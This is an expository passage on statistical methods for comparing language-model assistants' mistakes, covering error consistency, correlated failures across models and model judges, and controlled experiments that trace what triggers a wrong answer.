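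Good assistants make few mistakes, which makes their kinds of mistake hard to compare. Suppose assistant A makes 20 mistakes, 8 of them about pronouns, and assistant B makes 15, 3 of them about pronouns. The shares are 40% and 20%, so A seems twice as prone to this kind of mistake. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance would produce a split at least this uneven. If the 35 mistakes, 11 of them about pronouns, are dealt out at random, the probability that A gets exactly *k* of the 11 is

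C(20, *k*) × C(15, 11 − *k*)/C(35, 11)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. Adding up the probabilities of the observed split and all those that are no more likely gives a *p*-value of about 0.28, so the apparent doubling is weak evidence of any difference. If the true shares were 40% and 20%, the evaluator would need about 80 mistakes from each assistant for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That takes about 400 questions at 80% accuracy and 2,700 at 97%.

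Rangapur and Wang may have had enough mistakes in 2023 to compare the kinds each system made. Their human raters judged that 84% of ChatGPT-3's replies on CoQA and 93% of GPT-4's meant the same as the reference answers. If each system answered 991 questions, ChatGPT-3 made about 160 mistakes and GPT-4 about 70. The paper lists weaknesses such as a lack of common sense and difficulty with ambiguity, but it does not count how many mistakes were of each kind.

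Counting requires people to agree on what kind of mistake each one is. One person might class the reply that Cotton was happy as a misreading of the story. Another might think the assistant was answering about the end of the story, and a third that it was agreeing with whatever the question suggested. Evaluators usually have two people sort the same mistakes separately and calculate Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

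κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

If two people sort 100 mistakes into two kinds and each puts 70 in the first, they will agree on about 58 by chance (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58). If they actually agree on 75, κ is only 0.40.

Markers can agree on which models are best and still differ on which kinds of question the models answer badly. In *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, human markers and the model GPT-5.6 Sol gave 13 of 17 models the same rank, and their rankings of the other models differed by no more than two places. They agreed less closely on the order of the 27 question categories (rank correlation 0.878), especially for categories with few questions.

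Software can also sort mistakes into clusters, but the number of clusters is hard to interpret. *ProbeLLM* (2026) searches automatically for questions that a model gets wrong and clusters the failures. Models with higher error rates had more clusters, and the paper concludes that they fail in more diverse ways. But a model that makes more mistakes will usually have more clusters even if it has the same weaknesses as the others. If there are ten equally common kinds of mistake, a sample of 5 mistakes will include about four kinds on average, and a sample of 20 will include about nine.

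Printed examples are a poor guide to how often a mistake occurs. An assistant that answered 99% of 1,893 questions correctly would still make about 19 mistakes, enough for a researcher to fill a page with the strangest ones. Rangapur and Rangapur may have chosen the Cotton story for convenience, since it comes first in a public copy of the corpus. But two of their four messages in each conversation deliberately challenged the system, which ordinary users might seldom do. A buyer would learn much more from a random sample of mistakes, reported with the total number.

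### Whether two assistants fail on the same questions

Evaluators also compare which questions two systems get wrong. They can use the formula for Cohen's kappa here too, and the result is called error consistency. It measures how much more often two systems are right or wrong on the same questions than their accuracies alone would predict. If both have 80% accuracy and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68% by chance. The table compares this with two systems that agree on 80%.

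| Result, out of 100 questions | Unrelated mistakes | Systems that agree on 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 70 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 10 |
| Only one right | 32 | 20 |

The error consistency is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.375. A value of 1 would mean that the systems always succeed and fail together, and a negative value would mean that they tend to fail on different questions. Shared errors make it less reliable to check one assistant's answers with another. In this example, both are wrong on ten questions in 100, instead of the four expected if their errors were independent, and on those ten the second assistant may confirm the first one's mistake.

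It will do so only if it makes the same mistake, and error consistency doesn't account for which wrong answer each system gave. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore measures both how often the two systems are wrong together when at least one is wrong (10 out of 30 in the table) and how often they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. If they gave the same wrong answer on six of those ten questions, they would share a wrong answer on 20% of the questions that at least one of them missed.

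A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so two systems that both get it wrong must give the same answer. *A Qualitative Comparison of CoQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC* (2018) found that 21.4% of a sample of CoQA's questions were of this type. The question about Cotton's happiness is one of them, so the shared meaning of five wrong replies to it is expected, but their identical wording is more surprising.

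### Shared errors across companies

Recent studies have found that models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues took hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, HELM and one run by Hugging Face, and measured how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong.

| Measure | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
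| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong (%) | 60 | 42 |
| Expected from random choice (%) | 33 | 13 |
| Increase if both models come from one company (points) | 2.2 | 6.6 |

More accurate models agreed more in their mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for whether the models came from the same company. On HELM, accuracy mattered more than sharing a company. When one model's accuracy was a standard deviation higher (a typical difference between models), agreement in mistakes was about 5.5 points higher.

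*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that models used as judges also tend to be wrong in the same cases. Three leading models from different providers were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, two judges that are each wrong in 8% of cases are both wrong in about 5% of cases, compared with 0.6% if their errors were unrelated. Judges from different companies were about as similar as judges from the same company, so using judges from three companies protects against errors less than it seems to.

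How often models make the same mistakes depends on the task. *Do You Get the Hint?* (2025) tested models on Concept, a board game in which players guess a word from picture clues, and found very low correlations between the words that different models guessed. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that all large models behave alike, though shared training would not necessarily lead to shared failures on every task.

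Studies also disagree about whether better models fail more alike. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measured how often programs written by different models failed on the same inputs, on a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance. The average was 2.04, but stronger models' failures overlapped less. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.80, while the weaker Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-v2 scored 2.40.

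Kim and colleagues looked at which wrong answer the models chose, whereas the programming study looked at whether programs failed together. Faulty references could also explain part of Kim and colleagues' finding. When a question's reference answer is wrong, two models that both answer correctly seem to share a mistake. Such questions make up a larger share of better models' apparent mistakes, as the earlier calculation showed.

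### Why systems might make the same mistakes

Similar errors don't establish that two systems work in similar ways. *Critical Insights into Leading Conversational AI Models* says that a correlation of 0.82 between ChatGPT and GPT-4 could mean that they use similar methods to solve problems. For this figure, it cites a paper about how prompts affect ChatGPT's answers to health questions. The figure more likely comes from another work in its reference list, *Battle of the Wordsmiths* by Borji and Mohammadian (2023), which compares ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard.

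The review does not explain what the 0.82 correlation between ChatGPT and GPT-4 measures. If it compares their average scores in different subjects, a high value may mean only that both find the same subjects hard. If it compares their answers question by question, two systems with 80% accuracy would have to be right or wrong together on 94% of questions to reach 0.82. A later table in the review gives the same correlation for Claude and GPT-4, which come from different companies. The correlation is therefore poor evidence that ChatGPT and GPT-4 have similar methods, although they probably do, since OpenAI made both.

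Shared mistakes have several other possible causes, and an evaluator can look for signs of each.

| Possible cause | What an evaluator would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Hard questions | People and unrelated systems also fail, often with different wrong answers |
| Faulty reference answers | Strong systems agree on one answer, and experts agree with them |
| The same false statement on many websites | The wrong answer is common online, and systems drop it when they receive a correct passage |
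| Training on another model's replies | A later model repeats an earlier one's unusual mistakes |
| Similar training methods or design | The mistakes remain after the other causes are ruled out, and change when a developer changes the method |

When forecasting questions are hard, forecasters' errors can be correlated even if they share no information, because unexpected events can make everyone wrong in the same direction. Two strangers who give every event a 50% chance, for example, will make identical errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people in earlier research. The paper calls the three models "a single oracle with noise", but the comparison with people is fair only if the people faced equally unpredictable questions.

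Two models may make the same mistake because one was trained on the other's replies. LMSYS built the chatbot Vicuna by further training Meta's model LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. If Vicuna and ChatGPT make the same unusual mistake, Vicuna may have copied it. Commercial developers disclose so little about their training data that outsiders can't rule this out for most other pairs of models. The web also now contains many chatbot replies, so a developer can collect a rival's mistakes unintentionally.

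*Shared Imagination* (2024) had 13 models from four families write multiple-choice questions about things that don't exist, and then answer one another's questions. On average, they chose the answer that the model writing the question had marked as correct 54% of the time, about twice the 25% expected from guessing. Shared knowledge of facts can't explain this agreement, because the subjects were made up. The result suggests that the models have similar habits of invention. Those habits could come from similar data, similar training methods or imitation of other models, and the experiment doesn't show which. The models may also have picked up clues in the way the options were written.

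Two models listed under different names may be the same model. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of the test. They know of no publicly stated connection between the two. The match could come from a shared model or from a mistake in the leaderboard's records, and the answers alone don't show which.

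### Changing one thing at a time

An evaluator can test a possible cause of wrong answers by changing one feature of a question and keeping the rest the same. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, used this method to test whether models fail on groups of questions because they lack the same piece of knowledge. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the preference stayed with the letter and did not follow the question. It came mainly from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B.

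The apparent lack of knowledge was therefore mostly an answering bias, much like GPT-4's tendency to call almost every number composite. Ali also found that a single model's answers seemed to be correlated across questions when all the questions shared a random seed (the starting point for the random draws) or the same worked examples in the prompt. The correlation disappeared when the draws were independent.

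The same approach could show why an assistant says that Cotton was happy.

| Change | Result to look for |
|---|---|
| Delete the last line, where Cotton likes being special | A switch to "no" suggests that the assistant was answering about the ending |
| Ask how Cotton felt at the start of the story | A correct answer suggests that the original question was unclear about time |
| Ask whether Cotton was sad | Another "yes" suggests that the assistant tends to agree with the question |
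| Give the kitten a new name and colour | A different answer suggests that the assistant relied on a memorised story |
| Delete a sentence that has nothing to do with her feelings | A different answer suggests that almost any edit can change the reply |

The last change is a control. If deleting any other sentence has the same effect as deleting the ending, the ending has no special effect. The evaluator should also ask for several answers to each version.

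One story can show only what went wrong with that story. To learn whether misleading endings cause mistakes in general, the evaluator could write 40 stories with such endings and test each story with and without its ending. Suppose that removing the ending corrects the answer in 12 stories, makes a correct answer wrong in two, and does not change whether the answer is right in the other 26. If the endings had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 12 to two would occur about 1.3% of the time.

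Such an experiment identifies what triggers a mistake, but it doesn't show why the model is sensitive to it. Finding out why requires changing the model's training or design and testing it again. Chen, Wu and Leskovec did this when they trained models to handle requests that arrive in pieces. Outsiders can run similar experiments on open-weight models such as Mixtral, but they can't retrain Claude or GPT-4. Their training-based explanations of a commercial assistant's mistakes are usually hypotheses that only the provider can test.

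A buyer or regulator can often act without knowing why an assistant gave a wrong answer. One confirmed case of an assistant giving a wrong voting deadline shows that its safeguards do not always work. To estimate how often the assistant makes such errors, an evaluator can check its answers to a random sample of questions. If 12 of 200 are wrong, the error rate is 6%, with a 95% interval from about 3.5% to 10%. This estimate applies to questions chosen in the same way and put to the same version of the product with the same settings. If the provider says it has fixed the problem, the evaluator can draw another 200 questions and see whether the rate has fallen.
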